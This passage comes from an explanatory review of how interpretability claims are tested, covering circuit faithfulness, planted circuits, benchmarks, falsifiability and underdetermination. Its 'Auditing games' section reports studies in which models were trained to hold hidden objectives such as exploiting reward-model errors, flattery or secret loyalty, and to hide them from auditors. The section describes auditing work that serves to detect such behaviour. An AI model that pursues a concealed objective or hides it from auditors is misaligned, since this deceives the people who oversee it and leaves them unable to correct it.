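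incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

If the researcher removes the whole circuit they found, their explanation has no components left, but the rest of the model still performs the task using the other copy, so the incompleteness score is large.

Minimality is a test for unnecessary parts. For each component v in the circuit, there should be some set K such that v makes a clear difference once K is gone:

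contribution of v = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

The removal of K matters because a backup head contributes very little until the heads it backs up are missing.

Every component in the IOI circuit passed the minimality test, though some contributed as little as 1% of the original lead. The circuit did worse on completeness. It scored well when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole groups, but a search for the most damaging sets produced an incompleteness score of 3.09, or 87% of the full model's lead. Those sets mixed heads from several groups, and nobody could say what they had in common.

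The researchers also tried a simpler circuit with no backup heads and no heads that work against the answer. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads showed that this circuit was much less complete than the full one, and so a poorer explanation. Faithfulness alone would have favored it, because its faithfulness gap was smaller, at only 0.1.

The 87% figure also covers only attention heads. GPT-2 Small's other main components are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position in the text separately. Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running when they tested the circuit, and the model couldn't do the task at all when they removed every MLP after the first. So the circuit explains how information about names moves around the model, but leaves out much of the computation the task needs.

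### The normalised score

Some of a circuit's apparent success may come from whatever remains when everything is ablated. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, corrects for this with a normalised score:

normalised faithfulness = (circuit − fully ablated model) / (full model − fully ablated model)

Suppose the correct name's lead is 3.5 in the full model, 0.5 when researchers ablate everything, and 2.9 in the circuit. The normalised score is (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8. A plain ratio would give the circuit 2.9 / 3.5, or 83%, but it would also give an empty circuit 0.5 / 3.5, or 14%. With normalisation, an empty circuit scores 0 and a circuit that matches the full model scores 1.

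The score can fall outside that range. A circuit with a lead of 4.1 would score 1.2, meaning it favours the correct answer more strongly than the full model does. This often happens when a circuit omits components that reduce the correct answer's lead. A lead of 0.2 would give a score of −0.1, worse than the fully ablated model.

### The same circuit with a different ablation

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested the IOI circuit and changed only the details of the test. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections between components, scores rose substantially. The version of the test that best matches Wang and colleagues' claim uses connections at the word positions named in the circuit, and its median score was well over 100%. Scores fell when Miller and colleagues replaced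 average activations with activations from one other sentence, and fell again when they ablated at every word position. Some versions of the test gave scores below 0%.

The result also depended on the order of the calculation. Wang and colleagues averaged the leads over all sentences and then calculated a percentage. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives a substantially higher figure. Scores also varied widely between sentences. They were consistently higher when the repeated name came first, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matches the model poorly on many individual sentences, even though the average looks good.

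Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They showed that the choice of procedure can change the conclusion, using a tiny network built to output the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection in this network carries only information about position, which is the same for every text. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection seems essential. Patching in the activation from another text changes nothing, so the connection seems irrelevant. An earlier study had graded three automatic circuit-finding methods that relied on patching against an answer key based on zero ablation, and the methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues changed the key to match the methods, and had all three work on connections, all three scored perfectly.

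Both answers are valid because the ablation partly determines what the circuit has to explain. In GPT-2 Small, zero ablation suits researchers studying how the model predicts that a name comes next, while mean ablation suits those who take that prediction as given and study how the model predicts which name. An 87% score therefore means little without a description of the test, and researchers who choose the ablation after seeing the scores can easily pick one that gives a high score.

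### A network whose algorithm is known

Researchers have come much closer to a full explanation in a far simpler network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with only one layer to do addition modulo 113. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and has to give their sum, starting again from 0 when the total reaches 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7.

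According to Nanda and colleagues, the network learned to add by rotation:

1. It represents each input number as an angle, so that a and b become the sines and cosines of wa and wb. The frequency w is a multiple of 2π/113, so the angles repeat every 113 steps, as the task requires.
2. It combines these values using trigonometric identities from school mathematics, such as cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). This gives the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b.
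3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a+b−c)). This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.
4. It repeats the calculation at five frequencies and adds up the results.

The network needs several frequencies because a single one barely distinguishes some wrong answers from the right one. At one of its frequencies, 14 × 2π/113, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. At another, 35 × 2π/113, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 in total and this wrong one about 1.4.

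Nanda and colleagues first found regular waves at these frequencies throughout the network's weights and activations. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Of the 512 MLP neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. These patterns could exist without the network using them, so the researchers also intervened on the network.

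They replaced the activations of all 433 neurons with the values that the formulas predict. The network's loss, a measure of its error, rose by only 3% from a tiny value, and its accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network's performance considerably worse. Removing everything except the five frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. Finally, they removed only the ten directions in the MLP's output that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies. The loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 a network would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

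This is much stronger evidence than the IOI circuit's 87%. The claim includes the formula that the parts compute as well as their location, so researchers can replace the parts with the formula and check whether the network still works. This evidence was also easier to get, because the network only does addition and has just 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so the researchers could test them all. They still had to do a lot of manual work, and 79 neurons did not fit the single-frequency description well. As *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) notes, other networks trained on the same task can learn a somewhat different algorithm, so the explanation may not apply to them.

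The network quickly memorised its training examples, but did badly on other inputs until roughly the 10,000th pass through the data, when it suddenly improved. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking, and knowing the algorithm also helped Nanda and colleagues explain it. They measured how well saved copies of the network from earlier in training performed using only the five frequencies, and found that the rotation algorithm had been forming gradually since about pass 1,400. The sudden improvement came later, while the network was losing its memorised answers.

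Barez and colleagues think researchers have demonstrated such measures of hidden progress most completely in grokking. They also describe later work by Varma and colleagues, who explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. Varma and colleagues used this explanation to predict two new effects, and experiments confirmed both. Some networks lose their ability to generalise after further training, and others acquire it only in part.

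### Networks with a planted circuit

Researchers can build a mechanism into a network themselves, which gives them a known correct answer to check claims against, something they lack for GPT-2 Small. A tool called Tracr does this by translating a short program directly into the weights of a transformer. The resulting network implements the program's algorithm, but it is very unlike an ordinary trained network because most of its weights and activations are zero.

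In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic networks to contain known circuits. They assigned each step of a program to a component of a new transformer. During training, they repeatedly swapped the value of one step between two runs of the program and swapped the matching activation between two runs of the transformer. They penalised the transformer if its output then differed from the program's.

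An earlier version of this technique stopped there, but Gupta and colleagues found that components outside the intended circuit still affected the output. They therefore also swapped activations in those components and penalised any change in the output. The collection has 86 small transformers, including one with a simplified IOI circuit.

Gupta and colleagues tested five circuit-finding methods on 16 of these networks. ACDC, which patches connections one at a time and discards those that make little difference, did best. It clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which components it can switch off. An earlier comparison, which judged the methods against circuits found by hand, had not shown which of the two was better. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients did about as well as ACDC. It estimates the effect of patching each connection from the network's gradients, which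 measure how the output responds to small changes, so it doesn't have to patch them one at a time.

A simpler gradient method did poorly, possibly because of how Gupta and colleagues planted the circuits. They noticed that gradients in these networks were unusually small, perhaps because they had trained the networks until every swap gave the right result. The answer key is also flawed, because some components outside the planted circuits affect the output under zero ablation. The researchers think this may only reflect the unreliability of zero ablation. The networks are tiny and each runs a single algorithm, so success on them gives limited assurance that a method will work on a large language model.

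### The MIB benchmark

*MIB* combines one planted circuit with tests on four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The tasks include IOI, simple arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The benchmark has two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for finding where a model represents a particular variable.

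On the circuit track, a method has to produce circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards. The benchmark calculates the normalised faithfulness of each circuit and combines these values into two scores. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuits are from a faithfulness of 1 on average, so 0 is best. It is for researchers who want to explain what the model does. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is roughly the average faithfulness, so higher is better, and it is for researchers looking for the components that help the model succeed.

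Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients did best overall. Its CMD on the IOI task was between 0.01 and 0.04 for all four models, compared with about 0.7 for randomly chosen circuits. On the harder science questions, its CMD for Llama was 0.22. Its CPR on the IOI task for Gemma 2 was 3.20, so its circuits favoured the correct answer about three times as strongly as the whole model did. Such circuits may perform the task very well, but they don't describe what the model normally does.

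Some methods ranked quite differently on the planted circuit. Patching every connection separately gave the best CMD for IOI on GPT-2 Small. On the planted IOI circuit, it scored 0.28 at distinguishing true connections from false ones, while random guessing scored 0.44. The method is slow, so the researchers ran it on fewer examples, which *MIB* suggests may have lowered its score. Whatever the cause, the method that best recovers a planted circuit may not be the best on an ordinary model.

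*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition based on the benchmark, in which three teams entered new circuit-finding methods. One team improved CPR by averaging the results of several methods. Another discarded connections that seemed to help on some samples of the data and hurt on others, and achieved especially good CMD scores. But its method did much worse than older ones on multiple-choice questions with Llama, where its CMD was 0.45.

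On the variable track, researchers begin with a simple algorithm that the model might be using. For two-digit addition, the algorithm might have a variable that records whether to carry a one. In 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so the carry is 1. In 30 + 47, it is 0. If researchers set the carry in 17 + 25 to its value from 30 + 47, the algorithm outputs 32 instead of 42. They then take the activations that supposedly represent the carry when the model computes 30 + 47, patch them into its run on 17 + 25, and check whether the model also outputs 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps in which the model's output matches the algorithm's.

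Distributed alignment search, the most successful method on this track, learns directions in the activations by training on the proposed algorithm. On the multiple-choice task with Gemma 2, it averaged 77% across layers for a variable that records the position of the correct answer, compared with 63% for selected neurons and 51% for sparse autoencoder features. In general, sparse autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons. Distributed alignment search had an advantage because researchers specified what it should find, so *MIB* treats its scores as a target for methods that work without such help.

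No method found the carry convincingly. Scores for Gemma 2 were no better than chance, and Llama's best layer reached 65%. The models may not use a carry, or they may represent it in a way that these methods can't detect. Because the proposed algorithm is a guess, researchers can't tell from a low score whether the method failed or the guess was wrong.

### Auditing games

Researchers can also plant something larger than a circuit, such as an objective, and ask people to find it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which one group of researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective and four other teams investigated the model without knowing the objective.

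The hidden objective was to please reward models, AI systems that imitate human judgement to score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers made up 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude on documents describing all 52 and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which was good evidence that it had acquired the general objective and not just 47 separate habits. Finally, they trained it not to admit what it was doing.

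The teams had different levels of access to the model and its training data. To succeed, a team had to attribute the model's odd behaviour to errors in reward models and identify the 52 errors. Three teams succeeded, each after finding the few training documents that described the errors. The fourth team, the only one without the training data, failed.

The best team needed only 90 minutes of one researcher's time to find those documents. It gave the model a prompt about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and used a sparse autoencoder to see which features became active. Anthropic first took this as a sign that the team had extracted knowledge the model was concealing. But an ordinary search of the training data for text similar to the prompt found the same documents just as well.

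Anthropic describes another test in which the autoencoder did better. While the model wrote a recipe for a chocolate omelette, features related to reward-model errors were active, whereas a text search based on the recipe returned only more recipes. Turning those features on and off changed whether the model added chocolate. This intervention is evidence about the mechanism, unlike the teams' success in the game. Because there were only four teams, Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from their relative performance.

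*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned the game into a benchmark with 56 models and replaced the human teams with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The main models are versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. The agent talks to a model, uses one additional tool and then makes ten guesses. It succeeds if any guess is right.

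| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with prompts from another AI | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with prompts from another AI | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answers for it, with openings from another AI | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without access to the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit, and steering towards honesty made the agent perform considerably worse. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced useful evidence that the agent ignored or misunderstood. The results therefore measure how useful each tool was to one particular agent, and a more capable agent might get more out of the same evidence.

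### Why planted mechanisms may be easier to find

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on documents describing it and others on conversations demonstrating it. The models trained on documents were easier to audit. When these models had also been trained not to confess, using the weaker of two methods, the five tools that use a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The tools made almost no difference on the models trained on demonstrations. Whether interpretability appeared to help therefore depended largely on how the behaviour was planted.

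Training documents that describe a behaviour may leave traces that match the words an auditor would look for, but a behaviour that arises from ordinary training may not be described anywhere in the data. In the 2025 game, a small set of documents explained everything that was wrong with the model, and Anthropic points out that auditors can't count on this in real life. The auditors also knew there was something to find.

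Planted circuits have similar advantages. In *InterpBench*, each step of the program is assigned to a whole component, the same unit that the tested methods search for. Components outside the circuit are trained to have no effect. GPT-2 Small, by contrast, has backup heads and heads that work against the answer, and it uses the same components for many other tasks.

Planting can also make a mechanism harder to find, as the small gradients in *InterpBench* and the training against confessions in *AuditBench* show. Researchers can't tell from a planted example alone how well a method will work on a natural one. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that help auditors find planted behaviours also help them find natural ones.

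### Models trained to have small circuits

OpenAI researchers tried to make natural mechanisms easier to find by training language models in which most weights had to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). Each component then has few connections to others, so there are fewer routes to trace. Unlike the networks in *InterpBench*, these models did not have to follow an algorithm chosen in advance.

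The researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of a set of simple tasks, both in the sparse models and in dense models (the usual kind, with few zero weights) that predicted text about equally well. The circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller on average. When the researchers ablated only the few components in each circuit, performance fell sharply, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient. This test addresses one of the problems in GPT-2 Small, where removing the name movers had little effect because other heads took over.

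*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looks for explanations of single weights and finds them for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, but not in dense ones. A weight can still be part of several circuits and do something different in each, so an explanation based on one task may be incomplete.

The most widely used models are dense, and a sparse model may perform the same task in a different way. The OpenAI researchers are trying to connect the two by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between it and an existing dense model. They train the bridges so that a mixture of layers from both models predicts text well. If it does, the activations can be translated at those points, but researchers would still have to intervene on the dense model to find out whether it uses the same circuit.

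## Falsifiability: making a claim that a result could refute

The claim "this neuron is about doctors" isn't falsifiable, because nobody has said which results would show it to be wrong. If the neuron stays inactive on a sentence about a surgeon, someone defending the claim can reply that surgeons are a separate concept. If it activates on a sentence about a nurse, they can reply that nurses are close enough.

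Lee and colleagues imagine a translation system that turns "the doctor" into the masculine "el doctor". A falsifiable version of the claim, with invented numbers, might predict the effect of replacing the neuron's activation with its average over sentences about other professions. In 500 English sentences that mention a doctor of unstated gender, the probability of "el" should fall by at least 20 percentage points. In 500 sentences about men who are not doctors, it should change by less than 5 points. If either prediction fails, the claim is wrong.

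This version names the inputs, the intervention, the expected effect and the threshold for failure. But a failed prediction may refute only an assumption behind the test. For example, someone who predicted that GPT-2 Small would fail without its name mover heads would have been wrong because they overlooked the backup heads, but they would still have been right that the name movers copy names.

### How much a result should count

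Some falsifiable predictions are so safe that their success means little. The likelihood ratio measures how informative a result is:

likelihood ratio = P(result | claim is true) / P(result | claim is false)

Multiplying the odds that a claim is true by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports both a safe and a risky test of the same neurons. A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Yavuz picked the twelve neurons that seemed to matter most. Setting them to zero cut the correct option's lead by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons changed almost nothing. This result alone does not show that the chosen neurons carry information about the particular question, for example that it concerns France.

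But Yavuz had selected the neurons for this very effect, so a drop was likely whatever they carried. A riskier prediction is that the lead will also fall if their activations come from a different capital question. That should happen if the neurons carry information about the question, and there is little reason to expect it otherwise. With invented probabilities, and starting from a 50% belief in the claim, the two predictions compare as follows:

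| Prediction | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief after success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing the neurons reduces the lead | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 54% |
| Values from another question reduce the lead | 90% | 5% | 18 | 95% |

The risky prediction failed. Swapping in values from other questions made almost no difference, because the neurons' activations were nearly the same for every question. Zeroing them had removed a constant signal that the model relies on, and Yavuz found no evidence that it had removed anything specific to France. With the probabilities in the table, this failure has a ratio of 10% / 95%, or about 0.11, which reduces a 50% belief to about 10%.

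The hardest number to estimate is usually the probability of the result if the claim is false, because a claim can be false in many ways. The estimate has to average over every rival explanation, weighted by how plausible each one is. Researchers who overlook a rival that predicts the same result will set the probability too low and overrate their evidence.

Case-focused studies have the same problem when people use a task gain as evidence about a mechanism. SHIFT greatly improved a biography classifier's accuracy by switching off gender-related features. If those features represent gender as a general concept, the chance of such a gain is perhaps 90%. If they only respond to individual words such as "she", the chance is still perhaps 80%, since Tim Hua got the same gain by deleting such words. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so the gain is weak evidence that the features represent the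 general concept. A gain on biographies that reveal gender without any obviously gendered words would be much better evidence, because deleting words would probably fail there.

The same accuracy figures are very strong evidence for a different claim, that SHIFT improves this classifier. The claim that SHIFT beats every fair alternative was also falsifiable, and Hua's experiment was strong evidence against it.

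### Morcos and Leavitt on intuition

Much interpretability research never makes a risky prediction. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argues that the field relies too heavily on intuition, especially on striking pictures. In one dimension, most points drawn from a bell curve lie near the centre, but in a thousand dimensions nearly all of them lie in a thin shell at about the same distance from it, contrary to what people naturally expect. Neural networks also have very many dimensions, so intuitions from simple examples can easily mislead. The paper treats intuition as a useful source of hypotheses, but advises researchers to be more sceptical of a result the more intuitive it feels.

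Morcos and Leavitt's first case study is saliency maps. If two images differ in one feature and the model classifies them differently, a map should mark that feature. They cite work showing that many methods fail this test, and that many maps change when researchers alter the input without affecting the model's prediction. Some maps barely changed even when researchers replaced the network's learned weights with random ones. In one experiment, the maps did not improve volunteers' predictions of a model's answers to questions about images, and in another they improved predictions only slightly.

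The other case study concerns single neurons. Researchers often describe a neuron by the image that activates it most, or by the category it responds to. Such a description may be wrong. For instance, a neuron that responds to random noise may have a plain grey square as its computed "ideal" image. Even an accurate description may be unimportant. One well-known study found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, but the network still detected sentiment almost as well after other researchers removed the neuron.

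Removing class-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one class, from a trained network can't show whether the network needed to learn them. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained image classifiers with a penalty on class selectivity. The networks mostly performed well despite the penalty, and some performed better. Evidence from language models is more mixed, since in one study removing neurons selective for linguistic features hurt performance more than removing less selective ones.

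Morcos and Leavitt then show how to improve a hypothesis about selective neurons in stages:

| Grade | Hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Very weak | Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function. |
| Weak | If selectivity is important, networks should contain selective neurons. |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating selective neurons should reduce accuracy. |
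| Strong | Ablating a neuron selective for curves should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to its selectivity. If networks rely more on combinations of neurons, removing a curve direction spread across many neurons should do more damage. |

Only the very weak hypothesis is unfalsifiable, because "foundation" has no testable meaning. The weak one could fail but probably won't, since selective neurons may arise by chance or go unused. The average one specifies an intervention, but ablating almost any neuron might reduce accuracy a little. The strong hypothesis predicts which images the network will do worse on and tests two explanations against each other, so few other explanations would predict the same pattern. It would be stronger if it specified how far from proportional the damage must be to refute it.

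### Lee and colleagues' three standards

Lee and colleagues want to use interpretability to evaluate models, and they ask for claims that are reproducible and predictive as well as falsifiable. A reproducible method finds the same mechanism again across runs and small changes to the input. A predictive claim specifies what will happen under conditions that nobody has tested yet. They grade four families of methods:

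| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which base predictions on concepts chosen by experts | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family meets all three standards. The grades are judgements about whole families, and a careful study could do better than its family's row suggests. For example, someone can make a falsifiable claim from an attention map by predicting what will happen if the model can't attend to a certain word.

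Lee and colleagues' example of the doctor neuron shows why they want predictions as well. The training data can't show whether the neuron responds to doctors or to men, and the two explanations disagree only about sentences in which a doctor isn't a man or a man isn't a doctor:

| Sentence | If the neuron responds to doctors | If it responds to men |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor is a man. | Active | Active |
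| The doctor is a woman. | Active | Inactive |
| The plumber is a man. | Inactive | Active |

Sentences of the first type have a likelihood ratio of 1, so testing thousands of them would not help determine which explanation is right. A single sentence of either of the other two types could settle it. The answer also affects what engineers should do. If the neuron responds to doctors, switching it off might reduce a bias. If it responds to men, switching it off might only prevent the system from translating "the man" correctly.

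Lee and colleagues also imagine using interpretability to discover the bias before anyone has thought to look for it. Researchers might notice that the model's representations of gender and profession overlap, and write test sentences about female doctors even though the training data contain none. To make this a real prediction, they would have to commit beforehand to one measure of overlap, such as the angle between two sets of directions. Different measures can lead to different predictions, and researchers who choose one after seeing the results can usually find one that fits.

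### Thresholds set in advance

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tried to prevent this kind of flexibility by setting four numerical thresholds before analysing a small transformer (about 104,000 parameters) that tracks nested brackets. McCann's explanation was the trained network, slightly simplified, with a description of what each part does. McCann then applied the same tests to four more networks, trained from different random starting points but with the same input and output weights.

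| Test | Threshold | First network | Four other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in output probabilities | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | Three pass, one fails |
| Difference in weights | Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Correlation of predicted and measured effects (separate tests for patching and ablation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 and 0.9997 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

The first network missed the output threshold by a factor of 1.74. McCann kept the threshold, reported the miss, and traced most of it to the part of the output that counts how deeply the brackets are nested.

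McCann points out that the first network's other three successes were guaranteed. The weight test compared the network with itself. For the other two tests, McCann had planned to predict each component's effect with attribution patching, a quick estimate based on gradients. In three of the five networks, its predictions were negatively correlated with the measurements. McCann replaced it with integrated gradients, a method whose predictions must equal the measured effects apart from small numerical errors. The first network would then have passed whether or not McCann's explanation was correct, so the likelihood ratio was 1, and setting a threshold in advance couldn't make the tests informative.

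The tests on the other networks could fail, and most did. The networks behaved almost identically, but their weights differed and McCann's predictions about their components did not carry over. To explain this, McCann hypothesized that the networks hold much the same information in coordinate systems rotated relative to one another, and tested the idea with a sparse autoencoder trained on one network. It reconstructed another network's activations less accurately than always guessing the average would. After a single rotation of those activations, it worked almost as well as on the network it was trained on, and McCann got similar results with nine versions of Pythia-70M. But even the best alignment of the networks' weights left a difference about 280 times the threshold, so rotation explains only part of the failure.

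Fixing the analysis beforehand also makes unexpected results more credible. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the geometry of sparse autoencoder features, put its hypothesis, decision rule and threshold in writing before anyone inspected the measurements. The result was the opposite of the prediction. Without that written record, readers would have had more reason to suspect that someone had adjusted the analysis to get a surprising result.

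### Many explanations of one network

Even when researchers state their claims precisely and set their thresholds in advance, several explanations can pass every test. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls this underdetermination, meaning that incompatible explanations fit all the available evidence equally well.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured it in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, meaning it outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are various ways to compute XOR, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that not both are.

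The researchers first looked for circuits by running every possible part of the network on its own. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, for a total of 45,543 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that might implement them. They checked each match by swapping values, as *MIB* does for the carry in addition, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

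When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation either.

XOR has only four inputs, apart from the small amounts of noise that the researchers added, so it provides few opportunities to refute an explanation. A language model's behaviour on thousands of varied sentences might rule out many more. Still, there is evidence of the same problem in larger models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce a model's behaviour on the same task. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with a model's size that some very different sets of connections are bound to produce nearly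 the same output. If the model's top answer leads the alternatives by a wide enough margin, the small differences in output don't change the answer.

Yavuz found a concrete example of this in three language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as one leading from *The Lion King* to its hero Simba and then to the villain Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose twelve neurons and replaced their activations with values from the first step alone. In 28 cases the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of twelve, and in 17 of the 28 cases found two subsets that shared no neurons and could each cause the switch. Someone who had found only one of them might have called it the mechanism. Yavuz judged the switches by the scores of the two answers and did not check that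 each subset also changed the text the model wrote.

### Mappings flexible enough to fit anything

Méloux and colleagues' second search used causal abstraction, under which a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's activations has the same effect as changing the algorithm's variables. Researchers need a mapping that specifies which activations correspond to which variable. In practice they usually restrict this mapping to neurons or directions, though the definition doesn't require it.

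Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, a mapping with no limit on its complexity can perfectly match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. These assumptions include that each layer's activations still contain all the information about the input, and that for any output, some setting of those activations produces it. A sufficiently complex mapping can then recover the input from the activations, carry out the algorithm's steps, and choose new activations that produce the required answer. A perfect score would be certain whether or not the network uses the algorithm, which again means a likelihood ratio of 1.

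Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings on the task of completing sentences with the right name. The algorithm's single variable records the order in which the names appear. With a complex mapping, Pythia models matched the algorithm in 100% of tests even when their weights were random and they couldn't do the task.

Limiting the mapping and testing it on new names both make failure possible again. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only late in training, roughly as the model's own ability improved. Complex mappings trained on one set of names did badly on another. Neither remedy is fully satisfactory, though. Some networks appear to store information in non-linear ways, which a linear mapping would miss, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

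### Whether explanations need to be unique

One could reply that underdetermination does no harm. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view on which an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control a model. Physicists already accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* relates this pragmatic view to constructive empiricism, the view that science aims at theories that correctly predict what people can observe. On that view, researchers can use sparse autoencoder features to predict and steer a model without claiming that the features are the model's real concepts.

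Some of the variety among circuits does seem harmless. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of continuing a repeated sequence, varying only how common the words were. The circuits had different connections, but circuits found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small networks that really used two separate mechanisms.

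In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied the analysis instead of the words and reached a less comforting conclusion. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document how high-risk AI systems reach their decisions, and Mahale argues that two competent auditors using the same tool should produce compatible accounts. Mahale tested this with thousands of combinations of published analysis settings on GPT-2 Small's name-completion task, and translated each resulting circuit into a standard statement about its size and the layers it mainly uses. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73% of the time, above the 20% limit Mahale had set in advance. The most common statement attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the next most common to late layers.

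More than half of the combinations produced no circuit, and about half of the circuits came from one of the four scoring metrics, so the 73% partly reflects an uneven mixture. When Mahale ignored circuit size in the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, the figure fell to 27%, still above the limit. The circuits also agreed in function hardly more than chance would predict, so it is difficult to regard them as one mechanism described differently. Mahale studied only one model and one task, and Makou and colleagues used a different task, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

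Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a stricter standard than the pragmatic view. They make falsifiability part of the definition of mechanistic interpretability and say a faithful explanation must match a model's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. They also argue that the true explanation is unique, but accept that the most useful description of it depends on how much precision people need.

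The issue also matters to people who care only about prediction. The two explanations of the doctor neuron predict equally well until the system has to translate a sentence about a female doctor. Their predictions then differ, so at least one must be wrong. Users can safely treat rival explanations as interchangeable only on inputs where their predictions agree, and they have to find out which inputs those are.

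## Controls: ruling out results that the method would produce anyway

Suppose a probe predicts a person's gender from a language model's activations with 90% accuracy. A baseline, such as a list of gendered words, shows whether a simpler method works as well. One possible control is to train the same kind of probe on a copy of the model with random weights, which has learned nothing. If that probe also scores 90%, the original result is not evidence that the model learned about gender.

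The two comparisons can easily lead to different conclusions. A probe that performs worse than a word list may still reveal something about the model. It is also possible for a probe to beat every baseline because of information in the text rather than anything the model learned. A control helps researchers estimate how probable a result would be if the claim were false, which is one of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio.

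### Random weights and saliency maps

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some of the saliency maps Morcos and Leavitt criticised barely changed when the network had random weights. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back. At each stage they redrew the maps and measured how similar they were to the originals. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change a great deal.

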